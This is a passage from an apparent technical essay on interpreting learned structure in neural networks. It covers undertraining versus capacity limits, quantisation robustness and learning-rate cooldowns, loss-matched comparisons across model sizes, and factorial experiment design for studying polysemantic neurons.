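Undertraining can easily look like a shortage of capacity. After 100 exposures, models with gated layers, the kind used in LLaMA, stored 1.3 times less than GPT-2 models, but after 1,000 exposures the difference almost vanished. The gated models had learned more slowly, and a researcher who tested only the shorter training would have concluded that they had less capacity.

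In the second experiment, seven eighths of the training tokens were text with no useful facts. At 100 exposures, the models stored 20 times less useful knowledge than models trained without this text. When Allen-Zhu and Li put a special token in front of the useful passages, the models stored only 2 times less. The token added no parameters, so the models already had the capacity to store most of the missing knowledge.

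Later work also found that repetition matters. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) reviews a study by Lu and colleagues, who found that the number of facts a model stored grew in proportion to its size and depended strongly on the number of passes through the data. They estimated that memorising every fact in Wikidata, a large public database, would take about a trillion parameters and 100 passes. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* also cites evidence that 7-billion-parameter models acquire facts much more effectively than 1-billion-parameter ones, so size may affect how fast a model learns as well as how much it can hold.

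### Does training fill up the weights?

Quantisation has seemed to offer a direct test of whether a model's weights are full. It stores each weight of a trained model in fewer bits, so the model needs less memory to run. A typical 4-bit method divides the weights into groups of 128 and rounds each weight to one of 16 evenly spaced values. If training gradually fills the weights with information, rounding should damage a heavily trained model more, because it has less precision to spare.

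Ouyang and colleagues found this pattern in *Low-Bit Quantization Favors Undertrained LLMs* (2024). They used the Pythia models, whose developers published checkpoints from throughout training, and took 20 checkpoints at each of six sizes from 160 million to 12 billion parameters. They quantised these to 2, 3 and 4 bits, checked the trend with other methods and models, and released over 1,500 quantised checkpoints. For the Pythia models, the increase in loss followed

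ΔL = 0.017 × D^0.525 / (N^0.226 × P^5.50)

where P is the number of bits per weight. Doubling the number of training tokens increases the damage by 44%, while doubling the model's size reduces it by about 15%. Ouyang and colleagues suggested that undertrained models have not yet made use of their full precision. They proposed using the damage to measure how fully a model has trained, and predicted severe damage at 2 and 3 bits for models trained on 100 trillion tokens.

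The formula fits poorly with the idea that each parameter has a fixed capacity. If each one did, models of every size should suffer the same damage at the same number of tokens per parameter, but the formula predicts 23% more damage when both the model and the data double in size. In Ouyang and colleagues' table of predictions, 4-bit quantisation increases the loss by 0.2 at about 1,440 tokens per parameter for a model with 1 billion parameters, 640 for one with 7 billion and 250 for one with 70 billion.

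### The learning rate as a rival explanation

The learning rate of a Pythia model falls as training proceeds, so its later checkpoints have both seen more data and reached a lower learning rate. Catalan-Tatjer, Ajroldi and Geiping (2025) separated the effects of these two changes in *Training Dynamics Impact Post-Training Quantization Robustness*. They first examined SmolLM3, a model with 3 billion parameters whose developers kept the learning rate constant for about ten trillion tokens and then lowered it. The quantisation error rose early in training, stayed roughly level for trillions of tokens, and then rose sharply when the learning rate began to fall.

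They then trained a model with 160 million parameters on up to 100 billion tokens at a constant learning rate. At several points from 12 billion tokens onwards, they copied the model and finished training the copy with a cooldown, a final phase in which the learning rate decays. Quantisation error rose sharply during each cooldown, but it ended at a similar level in all the copies, although the longest run had used eight times as many tokens as the shortest.

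Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues also repeated a 2024 analysis by Kumar and colleagues, which had reported that damage grows with the number of tokens relative to model size. The damage did grow with the original schedule, in which the learning rate follows a cosine curve down to a low value. With a constant rate followed by a cooldown, it did not grow in the 160-million-parameter model and grew more slowly in the 70-million-parameter model. Much of the earlier trend therefore came from the learning rate, although the amount of data still had some effect in the smaller model.

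A likely mechanism is the shape of the loss around the final weights. If rounding changes the weights by a small vector δ, the loss at a minimum rises by about

ΔL ≈ ½ δᵀHδ

where H, the Hessian, describes how steeply the loss curves in each direction. Suppose the rounding errors are independent and the permitted values are a distance s apart. The average squared error is then s²/12, and the expected damage is s²/24 times the trace of H, the sum of its curvatures. Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues found that the trace stayed steady at a constant learning rate and rose abruptly during cooldown, as the quantisation error did.

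Part of the original idea could be right despite this result. A high learning rate keeps changing the weights, so a model cannot depend on their exact values. When the rate falls, the model can use finer differences between weights, and its loss drops at the same time as it becomes fragile. This cooldown may increase how much each weight can store.

Some of the other results count against this explanation. Models trained with a higher peak learning rate reached similar loss but suffered less damage from quantisation, so reaching that loss did not require the extra fragility. SmolLM3 also became less fragile when its developers trained it further on long documents. If its weights had run out of spare precision, more training should not have restored it. Researchers could test this directly by measuring how many bits of random strings a model stores before and after cooldown, with and without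 quantisation.

### Tests from 2026

*When Flat Minima Fail* (Armstrong, 2026) argues that the damage from quantisation starts to rise sharply because a model has stopped improving, not because the learning rate has decayed. Armstrong quantised all 154 checkpoints of the smallest model in Ouyang and colleagues' study. At step 77,000, when the model's perplexity (the exponential of the loss) was lowest, 4-bit rounding increased it by 13%. By the last step, 143,000, the increase was 517%, though the unquantised model had barely changed. The learning rate was still half its maximum when the damage began to rise sharply.

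This doesn't rule out the learning rate as a cause, because it fell steadily from 50% to 10% of its maximum in the same single run in which the damage grew. Armstrong also continued training from step 70,000 with the same schedule but about 8,000 tokens per step instead of two million. At step 100,000, the damage was 12%, compared with 47% in the original run, so the schedule alone does not determine the damage. But smaller batches make each step noisier, and these runs had a much worse perplexity, so we can't attribute the difference to the number of tokens either.

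Rounding to 8 bits never increased perplexity by more than 1%. The curvature formula predicts much the same result, though Armstrong took the small increase as a sign that the problem is specific to the 4-bit grid. The steps between 8-bit values are roughly 17 times smaller than those between 4-bit values, so the increase in loss should be about 17², or 289, times smaller. The 517% increase in perplexity at 4 bits corresponds to an increase of 1.82 in loss. Dividing that by 289 gives 0.0063, which is a 0.6% increase in perplexity. Armstrong measured 0.8%.

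The best evidence against the filling-up account comes from Watts, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*. They took a 1-billion-parameter model already trained on 4 trillion tokens and trained two copies on another 50 billion, one with the standard recipe and the other with sharpness-aware minimisation, which aims for low curvature. The copies had the same size and had trained on the same number of tokens, but the sharpness-aware one suffered 40% less damage from 4-bit quantisation.

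Watts and colleagues also found that longer training can make models more fragile. They fine-tuned models with 60 million parameters, training them further on a narrow task, and measured how much general ability the models lost. With the standard optimiser, models lost more ability the longer their original training had been. They lost less with sharpness-aware minimisation, even when the models being compared had equal loss before fine-tuning. Fine-tuning disturbs the weights differently from rounding, so this is indirect evidence about quantisation.

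*Understanding the Weight Averaging Mechanism in LLM Training for Post-Training Quantization* (2026) compared cooldown with averaging the weights from several points in training. In a model with 125 million parameters, averaging gave a perplexity of 31.8, almost as good as the best cooldown's 31.3. But the trace of the Hessian was 1,385 with averaging and 1,859 with cooldown. Averaging can therefore give a model most of the benefit of cooldown without the sharper curvature.

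Quantisation damage is a poor measure of how much of its capacity a model has used, because it also depends on the learning rate and optimiser. *Quantization Degradation in Large Language Models* (2026) found that it also varied widely with the quantisation method and the task, even at the same number of bits. Longer training probably increases the damage under some schedules, but that isn't evidence that the weights have run out of capacity.

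### Reading structure in current models

Developers now train many open models on far more than 20 tokens per parameter. The table lists some examples, with size and data terms calculated from the corrected constants. Most of these models were trained on more data than any run in the original fit, and on different text, so only large differences between the terms are meaningful.

| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter | Size term | Data term |
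|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 20 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| Pythia, largest | 12 billion | 0.3 trillion | 25 | 0.15 | 0.13 |
| OLMo 2, largest | 32 billion | 4–6 trillion | 125–190 | 0.11 | 0.05 |
| Apertus | 8 billion | 15 trillion | 1,900 | 0.17 | 0.03 |
| SmolLM3 | 3 billion | 11 trillion | 3,700 | 0.24 | 0.04 |
| OLMo 2, smallest | 1 billion | 4 trillion | 4,000 | 0.36 | 0.05 |

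In the last three models, the size term is five to seven times the data term. If such a model lacks a common feature, or mixes it with others, a shortage of some resource is a reasonable first guess. In a compute-optimal model, undertraining is just as plausible. If a model had 1 billion parameters and were trained on only 2 billion tokens, the data term would be 0.83, more than twice the size term, so a missing feature would be very weak evidence of limited capacity.

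However, these are averages over all text, and any model can have undertrained rare features. The size term also combines width and depth, so it doesn't show which resource is scarce. Underused layers or a saturated output layer may contribute to it.

We can test whether undertraining explains a structure by training one model at a constant learning rate and branching off cooldowns at about 20, 200 and 2,000 tokens per parameter. For a model with 160 million parameters, that means 3.2, 32 and 320 billion tokens. We then measure the structure before and after each cooldown. If mixed neurons separate between 20 and 2,000 tokens per parameter, stopping too early was the cause. If they change mainly during the cooldowns, the learning rate was the cause. If the mixing stays the same throughout, it could come from a shortage of capacity or from an early collision that doesn't increase the loss.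 All the cooldowns should have the same number of steps, because Watts and colleagues found that cooldown length affects fragility.

Among published checkpoints, those from a phase with a constant learning rate, as in SmolLM3, are preferable to intermediate checkpoints from a cosine schedule. Final releases can also mislead, because the released weights of SmolLM3 and the larger OLMo 2 models are averages of several checkpoints. Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues found that these averages were less fragile than the checkpoints that went into them, so the separate checkpoints are better evidence of what training produced.

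Comparisons between optimisers also need more than one token budget. Li, Gai and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Scale Reverses the Muon-AdamW Fine-Tuning Gap*, trained models with 30 to 600 million parameters. Muon always gave the lower loss before fine-tuning. After fine-tuning on mathematics, the models trained with AdamW did better on learning and forgetting combined once the number of tokens per parameter was high enough. The crossover came at 320 tokens per parameter for the smallest models and at only 10 for the largest. A study at 20 tokens per parameter would therefore have favoured Muon if it used the smallest models and AdamW if it used the largest.

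## Comparing models of different sizes at the same loss

Larger models usually reach a lower loss than smaller ones trained on the same number of tokens. If a model with 1 billion parameters has a structure that a model with 400 million lacks, the extra parameters may be responsible, or the larger model may just have learned more. A loss-matched comparison, which examines the models at checkpoints where they have equal loss on the same data, can help separate these possibilities. If the models then have the same structure, the difference in how much they had learned is enough to explain the original result. If they still differ, size or the course of training matters in some other way.

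Researchers often lack the measurements for such a comparison. When they find a circuit (a group of components that together carry out a task) in GPT-2 Small, they typically don't know whether it also exists in GPT-2 Medium, in a model trained with another random seed, or earlier in training. *Position* (2026) discusses this problem and calls for more study of how models change during training.

*Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* (2026) reports that switching off one attention head in the first layer of a model left it able to reproduce only five sequences from one set of memorised text and one from another. The search found such a head in models of up to about 1 billion parameters, but not in models with 1.4 billion or more. Larger models may spread memorisation over more heads, or they may do so only after learning more. Examining the 1.4-billion-parameter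 model at an earlier checkpoint, where its loss equals the smaller model's final loss, could help to distinguish these explanations.

### A worked pair

The loss formula, with the corrected constants from Besiroglu and colleagues, predicts how much training two models need to reach the same loss:

| Parameters | Training tokens | Size term | Data term | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 20 billion | 0.357 | 0.356 | 2.530 |
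| 400 million | 20 billion | 0.491 | 0.356 | 2.664 |
| 400 million | 73 billion | 0.491 | 0.222 | 2.530 |

The smaller model needs 3.6 times as many tokens as the larger one to reach the same loss, which takes about 46% more compute. It trains on 182 tokens per parameter, compared with 20 for the larger model.

As the size gap grows, it soon becomes impractical to train the smaller model until it catches up. A model with 200 million parameters would need about 920 billion tokens to reach a loss of 2.53, and one with fewer than about 137 million could never reach it, because its size term alone would keep the loss above that value. We would then have to match the models at a higher loss, using an earlier checkpoint of the larger one.

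The predicted match depends on the constants used in the formula. With the original, unrounded constants, it is at 62 billion tokens instead of 73 billion. *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (2026) fitted the same formula to 217 of the Chinchilla data points, and its constants give a match at 93 billion. The formula is therefore useful for deciding which checkpoints to save, but we have to measure the losses to find the actual match.

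### Finding the matching checkpoints

We need to evaluate both models on the same held-out text, and they should preferably share a tokeniser, the program that splits text into tokens. If the tokenisers differ, we can convert the loss per token to bits per byte by dividing it by ln 2 and by the average number of bytes per token. A loss of 2.53 nats per token is 0.91 bits per byte if tokens average 4 bytes, but 0.81 if they average 4.5, so two models with the same loss per token can have different losses per byte.

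The architecture should also be the same apart from size. *Architecture, Not Scale* (2026) compared models with standard multi-head attention to models with grouped-query attention, in which several heads share part of their computation. It found circuits concentrated in one or two heads with grouped-query attention, but spread over tens to hundreds with multi-head attention. If the larger model also used a different type of attention, we could easily mistake the effect of attention for an effect of size.

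Each model size needs its own tuning, and small models need the most. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) tried random training settings at several sizes. At 4 million parameters, 7.9% of the settings came within 0.1 bits per character of the best loss, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. Poor tuning also changes how much training a model needs to reach the matched loss. If it added 0.02 to the loss of our 400-million-parameter model, the model would need 94 billion tokens instead of 73 billion, and the extra training could change the learned structure.

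Checkpoints should be close together around the expected match. In our pair, 10% more tokens lowers the loss by about 0.012 in the larger model and 0.008 in the smaller one, so saving a checkpoint every 10% is usually enough. We can then interpolate the structure measure M between the two checkpoints on either side of the target loss L\*:

M\* = M₁ + (M₂ − M₁) × (L₁ − L\*) / (L₁ − L₂)

If a layer has 42 mixed neurons at a loss of 2.54 and 38 at 2.52, linear interpolation gives 40 at 2.53. This estimate assumes that the structure changes smoothly, which we can check by measuring another checkpoint in between.

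The tolerance on loss should depend on how fast the structure is changing. In this example, an error of 0.005 in the loss changes the count by one neuron. That is acceptable if the count varies by four neurons between seeds, but not if we are trying to detect a difference of one.

Both models should be in the same phase of the learning-rate schedule. The formula suggests that the 12-billion-parameter Pythia model reached the 1-billion-parameter model's final loss after roughly 23 billion of its 300 billion tokens. Its learning rate was still close to the maximum at that point, whereas the smaller model's had fallen to its minimum by the end of training. Training each model at a constant learning rate and branching off cooldowns of equal length, as in the test for undertraining, avoids this mismatch. For our 400-million-parameter model, we could start branches at 60, 70, 80 and 90 billion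 tokens and interpolate between the finished branches.

Several seeds are necessary at each size, and averaging over neighbouring checkpoints also helps. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) tested whether training on an artificial language before ordinary text improves a model's grammar. For one 500-million-parameter model, this training seemed to raise the score by 2.93 points at step 10,000. The average difference over six checkpoints from steps 5,000 to 10,000 was −0.28 points.

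### Does equal loss mean equal ability?

A loss-matched comparison is easiest to interpret if loss is a good summary of what a model has learned. The best evidence that loss is a good summary comes from tests of ability. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) trained three models, with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters, on the same mixture of English and Chinese text. They tested checkpoints on 12 tasks, including trivia questions and school maths problems. When they plotted the scores against training loss, the three models followed the same curve. On four of the harder tasks, all three scored at chance level until their loss fell to about 2.2, and then began to improve.

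Another 28 models with 300 million to 6 billion parameters, each trained with its own complete learning-rate schedule, also mostly followed common curves, although they stayed near chance on the four hard tasks. An ability that seems to require a large model may therefore require only a low loss.

Du and colleagues used plots, and correlations that pooled the three models, to judge whether models of different sizes scored alike at the same loss. A correlation of −0.99 between loss and score mostly shows that models improve as they train, and size could still have a small effect at equal loss. Du and colleagues also found an exception in published results for the LLaMA models, where early in training the largest model did worse than smaller ones with the same loss. They suggest that smoothing of the published curves may have caused this.

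Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs on the Line*, used more than 6,000 checkpoints to study how a model's loss on one dataset, Lₓ, relates to its loss on another, L_y. They fitted the formula

L_y ≈ K(Lₓ − Eₓ)^κ + E_y

where Eₓ and E_y are the lowest losses that such a model could reach on the two datasets, and K and κ are constants. Models with different widths and depths lay on the same curve. Changing the learning rate, its schedule or the weight decay made no noticeable difference within the ranges they tried, but changing the training data moved the curve substantially.

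They trained one 417-million-parameter Llama model on FineWeb-Edu and another on C4, both collections of web text. The two models had the same average loss, 3.58, on five held-out datasets, but their average losses on the correct answers to five sets of test questions were 4.04 and 4.78 respectively. We therefore can't match models by loss if they were trained on different data.

Models trained on the same data had fairly close losses even when their architectures differed. A Llama and a Mamba model of about the same size, both trained on FineWeb-Edu, each had a loss of 2.90 on new text from that collection, and their average test losses were 4.04 and 3.88. But their losses on one set of science questions differed by 0.46, so models with similar average losses can still differ greatly on particular tasks.

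### Evidence that loss leaves something out

Liu, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream*, reached a different conclusion by examining internal representations. They trained models on text from three artificial sources: a random grammar, a hidden Markov model and a small language model. Because they knew the true probabilities, they could calculate the lowest possible loss and train each model until it nearly reached that loss. They then trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that takes a model's internal representations as input. At almost the same loss, probe accuracy was higher for larger models, by 6.9, 4.5 and 2.0 percentage points on the three sources.

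Randomly projecting every representation onto 512 dimensions didn't affect the final performance, so the improvement doesn't seem to come from wider models giving the probe more numbers to work with.

Accuracy depended on the course of training as well as on model size, and it continued to rise after the loss had levelled off. Liu, Xie and colleagues also trained a 235-million-parameter model with an additional objective designed to make its representations less useful for the later task. Its loss was 3.206, compared with 3.204 for the ordinary model, but its accuracy on one task was 83.1% instead of 89.9%. The two models had the same architecture and size, so loss cannot fully describe what a network represents.

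A difference between model sizes at equal loss may not be caused by capacity. Liu, Xie and colleagues point out that a large model could reproduce a smaller one by setting its extra weights to zero. Extra parameters therefore don't force the large model to learn better representations. The researchers argue that training favours solutions where the loss surface is flat, and that larger models have flatter solutions.

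These models were also much closer to the lowest possible loss than ordinary language models are. On the grammar data, that minimum was 3.196, and the two 235-million-parameter models were 0.010 and 0.008 above it. A tolerance of 0.01 would cover everything that either model still had to learn. In our worked pair, both models are about 0.71 above the minimum, so the same tolerance is reasonable there. The effect of size that Liu, Xie and colleagues measured may be smaller in models so far from the minimum.

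Even so, loss can be misleading in more realistic models. *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026) compared 1-billion-parameter models trained on the same amount of data. The model trained with a weight decay of 0.1 had a loss of 2.609 and the one trained with 0.3 had a loss of 2.621, but the second model did noticeably better after fine-tuning.

Lower loss can accompany worse representations. Sagawa and Kojima (2026), in *How Well Do Large-Scale Chemical Language Models Transfer to Downstream Tasks?*, trained models on molecules written as strings of symbols. The loss of a 4.87-million-parameter model fell throughout four passes through the data, but on 26 of 36 tasks, linear probes tended to get worse as the loss fell. Performance generally peaked before the end of the first pass. Larger models tended to do better, but comparing models at the same loss would exaggerate their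 advantage if the smaller model had trained for more of these harmful extra passes.

The studies measured different things, which probably explains much of the disagreement. Du et al. and Mayilvahanan et al. tested what models predicted, without any further training. The other three studies tested how useful the representations were for a new task. Loss depends only on a model's predictions, so it should be a better guide to those than to the representations behind them. Lourie et al. call the link between loss and ability the "perplexity-capability correspondence" and assume it in their experiments. This assumption seems reasonable when the outcome is a test score, but a study of learned structure has to measure that structure directly.

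*Learning to Read Out* (2026) also warns that similar final losses don't make the final models identical. Its training runs differed by up to 2.08 in loss after 268 million tokens but finished with similar losses.

### Comparing circuits and features

Some recent studies have compared the internal structure of models matched on something other than loss. *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough* (2025) compared induction heads, which copy earlier text, in models with 130 million, 500 million and 1 billion parameters trained with equal compute. Under ordinary training, the strongest heads stood out less in the largest model than in the smaller ones. The researchers note that they would need measurements from several checkpoints to tell whether the largest model had recruited more heads early on or spread the copying over more heads later.

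They also distinguish between having induction heads and relying on them, and they tested reliance by removing the heads. A loss-matched comparison should include both measurements, since two models could have equally strong heads but depend on them to different degrees.

Comparing models at corresponding checkpoints can give inconsistent results across model families. *When Do Concepts Become Functionally Sufficient During Language-Model Training?* (2026) measured how closely selected concepts reproduce a model's predictions. The measure was lower for the larger model in 92.8% of comparisons between Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M, but in only 20.7% of comparisons within the EuroBERT family. Matching the models by loss could show whether differences in training progress explain this reversal.

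To find out whether two models have the same features, we can train a crosscoder, a sparse autoencoder that uses one set of latents for both models but gives each latent a separate direction in each model. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) explains that this works even if the models have different widths. If a latent's directions in models A and B are d_A and d_B, its relative norm is

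R = ‖d_A‖ / (‖d_A‖ + ‖d_B‖)

An R near 1 means only model A has the feature, and an R near ½ means both models share it. Training favours shared latents because they can reduce the reconstruction error in both models. A crosscoder may therefore exaggerate how similar two models of different sizes are. Training another crosscoder on two models of the same size, trained from different seeds, would provide a baseline.

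Matching models on loss also makes it easier to compare how well the crosscoder fits each one. Researchers often measure fit by replacing a model's activations with the crosscoder's reconstruction and recording how much the loss increases. *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) found smaller increases for less trained models because their loss was already high. When both models have the same loss, this effect can't make the crosscoder seem to fit one size better than the other.

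### What an equal average can hide

Two models can have the same average loss but be good at different things. Suppose 90% of the tokens are common and 10% are rare:

| Model | Loss on common tokens | Loss on rare tokens | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.2 | 5.5 | 2.53 |
| B | 2.3 | 4.6 | 2.53 |

If model B has more neurons that respond to rare names, it may simply have learned more about rare names, even though the two models have the same average loss.

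We can reduce this problem by matching the models' loss on the tokens that the structure helps to predict. For induction heads, these are tokens that repeat earlier text, and for neurons that respond to names, they are names. We usually can't match every class of token at the same checkpoints, so each structure may need its own pair of checkpoints. Comparing losses on individual tokens is also useful. If two models of different sizes have the same average loss, but their losses on individual tokens differ more than those of two seeds of the same size, they have probably learned different things.

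### Why a second comparison is necessary

Matching by loss gives the smaller model more training. *Neurograf v1* (2026) describes this problem in two Romanian language models, with 160 million and 560 million parameters. The larger model's embeddings had collapsed more, but the smaller model had trained on far more tokens per parameter. Two models were not enough to tell whether size or the amount of training caused the difference.

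A simple calculation shows how this can mislead us. Let s be the logarithm of the number of parameters and t the logarithm of the number of tokens. Over a small range, suppose that the structure measure and the loss are

M = as + bt + constant

L = −cs − dt + constant

If two models differ by Δs in size, the difference in structure is aΔs at equal tokens and (a − bc/d)Δs at equal loss. The second difference can be large even if a is zero. For example, suppose each doubling of the training tokens removes ten mixed neurons, whatever the model's size. The smaller model in our worked pair is trained on 3.6 times as many tokens, or nearly two doublings, so at equal loss it has about 19 fewer mixed neurons than the larger one, even though the two have the same number at equal tokens.

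The opposite error is to hide a real capacity effect by matching the models' losses. Suppose each feature a model learns lowers the loss by the same amount. A small model has room for 300 features and has learned 300. A large model has room for 1,000, but we choose the checkpoint where its loss equals the small model's, so it has also learned 300. We might conclude that size doesn't affect the number of features learned, even though only the large model can learn more. Matching hides the effect because limited capacity kept the small model's loss high.

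Comparing the models again at equal tokens helps to detect both errors:

| At equal loss | At equal tokens | Most likely interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Same | Different | The structure depends on how much the model has learned, which may itself depend on capacity |
| Different | Same | The smaller model's extra training changed the structure |
| Different | Different | Size has an effect that loss doesn't capture, or training length also contributes |
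| Same | Same | No sign that size matters in this range |

The first result doesn't rule out limited capacity, but further training can test that explanation. By the corrected formula, the 400-million-parameter model's loss would fall to 2.31 with unlimited data, and the 1-billion-parameter model's to 2.17. Suppose both models have the same mixed neurons at a loss of 2.53. Limited capacity explains this better than insufficient training if the neurons separate in the larger model only once its loss falls below 2.31, and stay mixed in the smaller model after its loss has levelled off.

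## Carrying out a full diagnosis

A researcher who has found mixed neurons, or any other learned structure, can run several useful tests before training anything new. It makes sense to start with these, because retraining takes the most time and compute. They may show that the structure came from the measurement, or help the researcher decide which training runs are worth doing.

### The order of the tests

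1. Name the resource that may have been scarce, and write down what each explanation predicts for the later steps. This costs nothing, and it prevents us from choosing an explanation because it fits the results. Jeffares and van der Schaar illustrate the danger with a parody. They rounded networks' parameters, counted the prime numbers among them, and found that the count tracked test performance through both double descent and grokking.
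2. Reanalyse the existing activations without the suspect examples, and compare the result with leaving out the same number of random ones. We can also sort the inputs by suspected cause, as *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* did with shared words and shared meanings.
3. Measure the structure at saved checkpoints. If two features overlap from the start of training, they may have collided by chance. If the structure changes mainly during the cooldown, the learning rate is a more likely cause.
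4. Build a solution without the structure by hand, if the task is simple enough, and compare its loss with the trained network's. Failing to build one is weak evidence, because we may have missed it.
5. Change the statistics of the data and retrain at the same size, for example with five seeds on the original data and five on data with scrambled correlations.
6. Change the optimiser, tune each one separately and compare the networks at equal loss.
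7. Sweep the width, correcting the learning rate and measuring effective capacity at each width. This usually costs the most. If compute grows with the square of the width, and we use three widths that each double the last, the widest networks take 76% of the compute.

Simon, Kunin and colleagues point out in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) that researchers can record every weight, activation and gradient during training. If we save frequent checkpoints in steps 5 to 7, we can therefore repeat step 3 on the new networks with little extra work.

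We can stop at step 2 if no structure remains. Otherwise, we still need all the later steps even if one gives a clear result, because several explanations can be true at once.

### Changing several factors together

Steps 5 to 7 change one factor at a time. *From Screening to Optimization*, a guide to designing nanoparticle experiments, warns that this approach misses interactions, where the effect of one factor depends on another.

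In *Do Frontier Model Ingredients Add Up?*, Sengupta (2026) tested five changes to a language model with about 51 million parameters. One of them, a gate on the attention output, lowered the loss by 0.019 when added alone to the basic model. Averaged over 16 combinations of the five changes, it raised the loss by 0.002, which is within the noise. A researcher who tested the gate only on the basic model would have recommended it for models where it may not help.

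A factorial experiment detects such differences by testing the factors in combination. Kahan, Juszczak and colleagues explain the method for medicine in *Guidance for protocol content and reporting of factorial randomised trials* (2025). There, each treatment and its alternative form a factor, and the options within a factor are its levels. For a network, we could use three widths, two dataset sizes and two optimisers. This gives 12 combinations, or cells, and five seeds per cell make 60 runs. Runs from the earlier steps can count towards the 60 if they used the same settings.

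Much larger designs have been used before. *An Analysis of Optimizer Choice on Energy Efficiency and Performance* (2025) reports 360 runs, covering every combination of three image datasets, eight optimisers and 15 seeds. However, its network for handwritten digits had about 420,000 parameters, while those for the other two datasets had over three million. Differences in results between the digits and the other datasets could therefore come from network size.

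Leaving out some cells saves compute, but it makes some effects impossible to separate. Sengupta ran only 16 of the 32 possible combinations, chosen so that the effects of single changes and pairs could be separated from each other, though not from interactions among three or four changes. Leaving out half the cells is a bigger problem when there are fewer factors. If we had two levels each of width, data and optimiser, and ran a balanced half of the eight cells, we couldn't separate the optimiser's effect from the interaction between width and data. Extra seeds wouldn't help, because we would estimate both effects from the same comparison.

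### A worked example with invented numbers

Suppose a layer with 50 neurons, trained with optimiser A, represents 100 known features, and most of its neurons are mixed. We train networks with 50, 80 and 200 neurons, so that two widths are below the number of features and one is well above it. We use optimiser A and a second optimiser, and train on a small dataset of 20,000 examples and a large one of 200,000 for the same number of steps. At each width, both optimisers reach the same loss and the networks represent all 100 features.

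The polysemantic fraction is the percentage of occupied neurons that respond to at least two features. A neuron is occupied if it responds to at least one. Counting empty neurons would make the fraction fall in wider layers even if no features had separated.

All the results in this table are invented. Each is an average over five seeds:

| Neurons | A, small dataset | A, large dataset | B, small dataset | B, large dataset |
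|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 81% | 79% | 61% | 59% |
| 80 | 45% | 43% | 33% | 31% |
| 200 | 2% | 2% | 1% | 1% |

A factor's main effect is the difference it makes when we average over the other factors. The average is 42% with optimiser A and 31% with B, so the optimiser's main effect is 11 points. The main effect of dataset size is only 1.3 points.

An interaction is a difference between differences. Switching from A to B lowers the fraction by 20 points with 50 neurons, 12 with 80 and 1 with 200. The interaction, comparing the narrowest layer with the widest, is therefore 20 − 1 = 19 points. The main effect of 11 points understates the optimiser's effect at 50 neurons and overstates it at 200.

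Seed variance is how much the results vary between runs that differ only in their random seed. Suppose the standard deviation is 4 points in the two narrower layers and 1 point in the widest. The 19-point interaction then has a standard error of about 1.8, so it is far too large to be noise. The effect of dataset size has a standard error of about 0.9, so it could be zero or as large as 3 points.

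Both the shortage of neurons and the choice of optimiser contribute to the mixing. With either optimiser, the mixing almost disappears when there are plenty of neurons, so the shortage was necessary for most of it. When neurons are scarce, the optimiser also matters. With 50 neurons, B concentrates the sharing in fewer neurons, although it doesn't remove the need to share.

The small effect of dataset size counts against accidental correlations, but not against real ones. To test the real correlations, we could replace the two dataset sizes with original and scrambled data of the same size, again using 60 runs.

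### Changing one result

Now suppose that networks with 200 neurons had a polysemantic fraction of 23% with optimiser A, while every other result stayed the same. The optimiser's effect at that width would be 22 points, about as large as with 50 neurons.

A shortage of neurons could not explain this mixing, because the layer has two neurons per feature and optimiser B finds a solution with almost no mixing at the same width and loss. Features may instead share neurons by chance, since the observed share of mixed neurons is close to what random placement predicts. If 100 features land on 200 neurons at random, we expect about 79 occupied neurons, of which 18 (23%) have at least two features. To test this explanation, we could train networks with 800 neurons, where we would expect 6% by chance.

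The altered result would also change the remedy. With the original results, widening the layer to 200 neurons is enough to remove nearly all the mixing, but with the altered result we would have to change the optimiser as well.

### Can we divide the credit?

It is natural to ask how much of the mixing comes from each cause, but an interaction means there may be no single answer. In the original example, we can go from 50 neurons with optimiser A to 200 neurons with optimiser B in either order:

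| Order | First change | Second change |
|---|---|---|
| Optimiser, then width | 80% to 60% | 60% to 1% |
| Width, then optimiser | 80% to 2% | 2% to 1% |

The optimiser accounts for 20 points if we change it first and one point if we change it second, so a claim that it caused a quarter of the mixing would depend on an arbitrary choice of order. It is better to report the effect of making each change alone to the original network, and then the effect of making both together.

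### When an interaction depends on the scale

An interaction can also depend on how we express the measure. At 200 neurons, the optimiser's effect nearly disappears in percentage points but grows in relative terms. B has about three quarters as much mixing as A in the narrower layers and half as much in the widest. But only about 100 neurons are occupied at that width, so A has two mixed neurons and B has one.

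Other fields have the same problem. *Choice of phenotype scale is critical in biobank-based G×E tests* explains that interactions between genes and environment can appear or disappear when researchers transform the measurement scale. *Behavioral measures of attention and cognitive control* recommends repeating the analysis with several plausible transformations. For the polysemantic fraction, we could compare results in percentage points with results as ratios.

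In our example, more than a trace of mixing occurs only when there are too few neurons, whichever scale we use to measure it. We are less sure that the optimiser stops mattering in wide layers, because this holds only when we measure in percentage points.

An effect that changes direction is more convincing, because no transformation that preserves the order of the results can remove the reversal. *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (Manir and Rupa, 2026) found such a reversal in networks trained to add numbers modulo 97. In one setting, two of five networks with ReLU generalised in time, but none of five with GELU, a smoother alternative, did. In another setting, all ten generalised, and the average delay before generalisation was less than a quarter as long with GELU as with ReLU. Manir and Rupa attribute the reversal mainly to weight decay, but the two settings also differed in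 width and learning rate. A factorial design that varied all three independently could show which mattered.

### How many seeds are enough?

Interactions are harder to measure than main effects. In an experiment with two factors, two levels each and N runs in total, let σ be the standard deviation between seeds. The standard errors are

main effect: 2σ/√N

interaction: 4σ/√N

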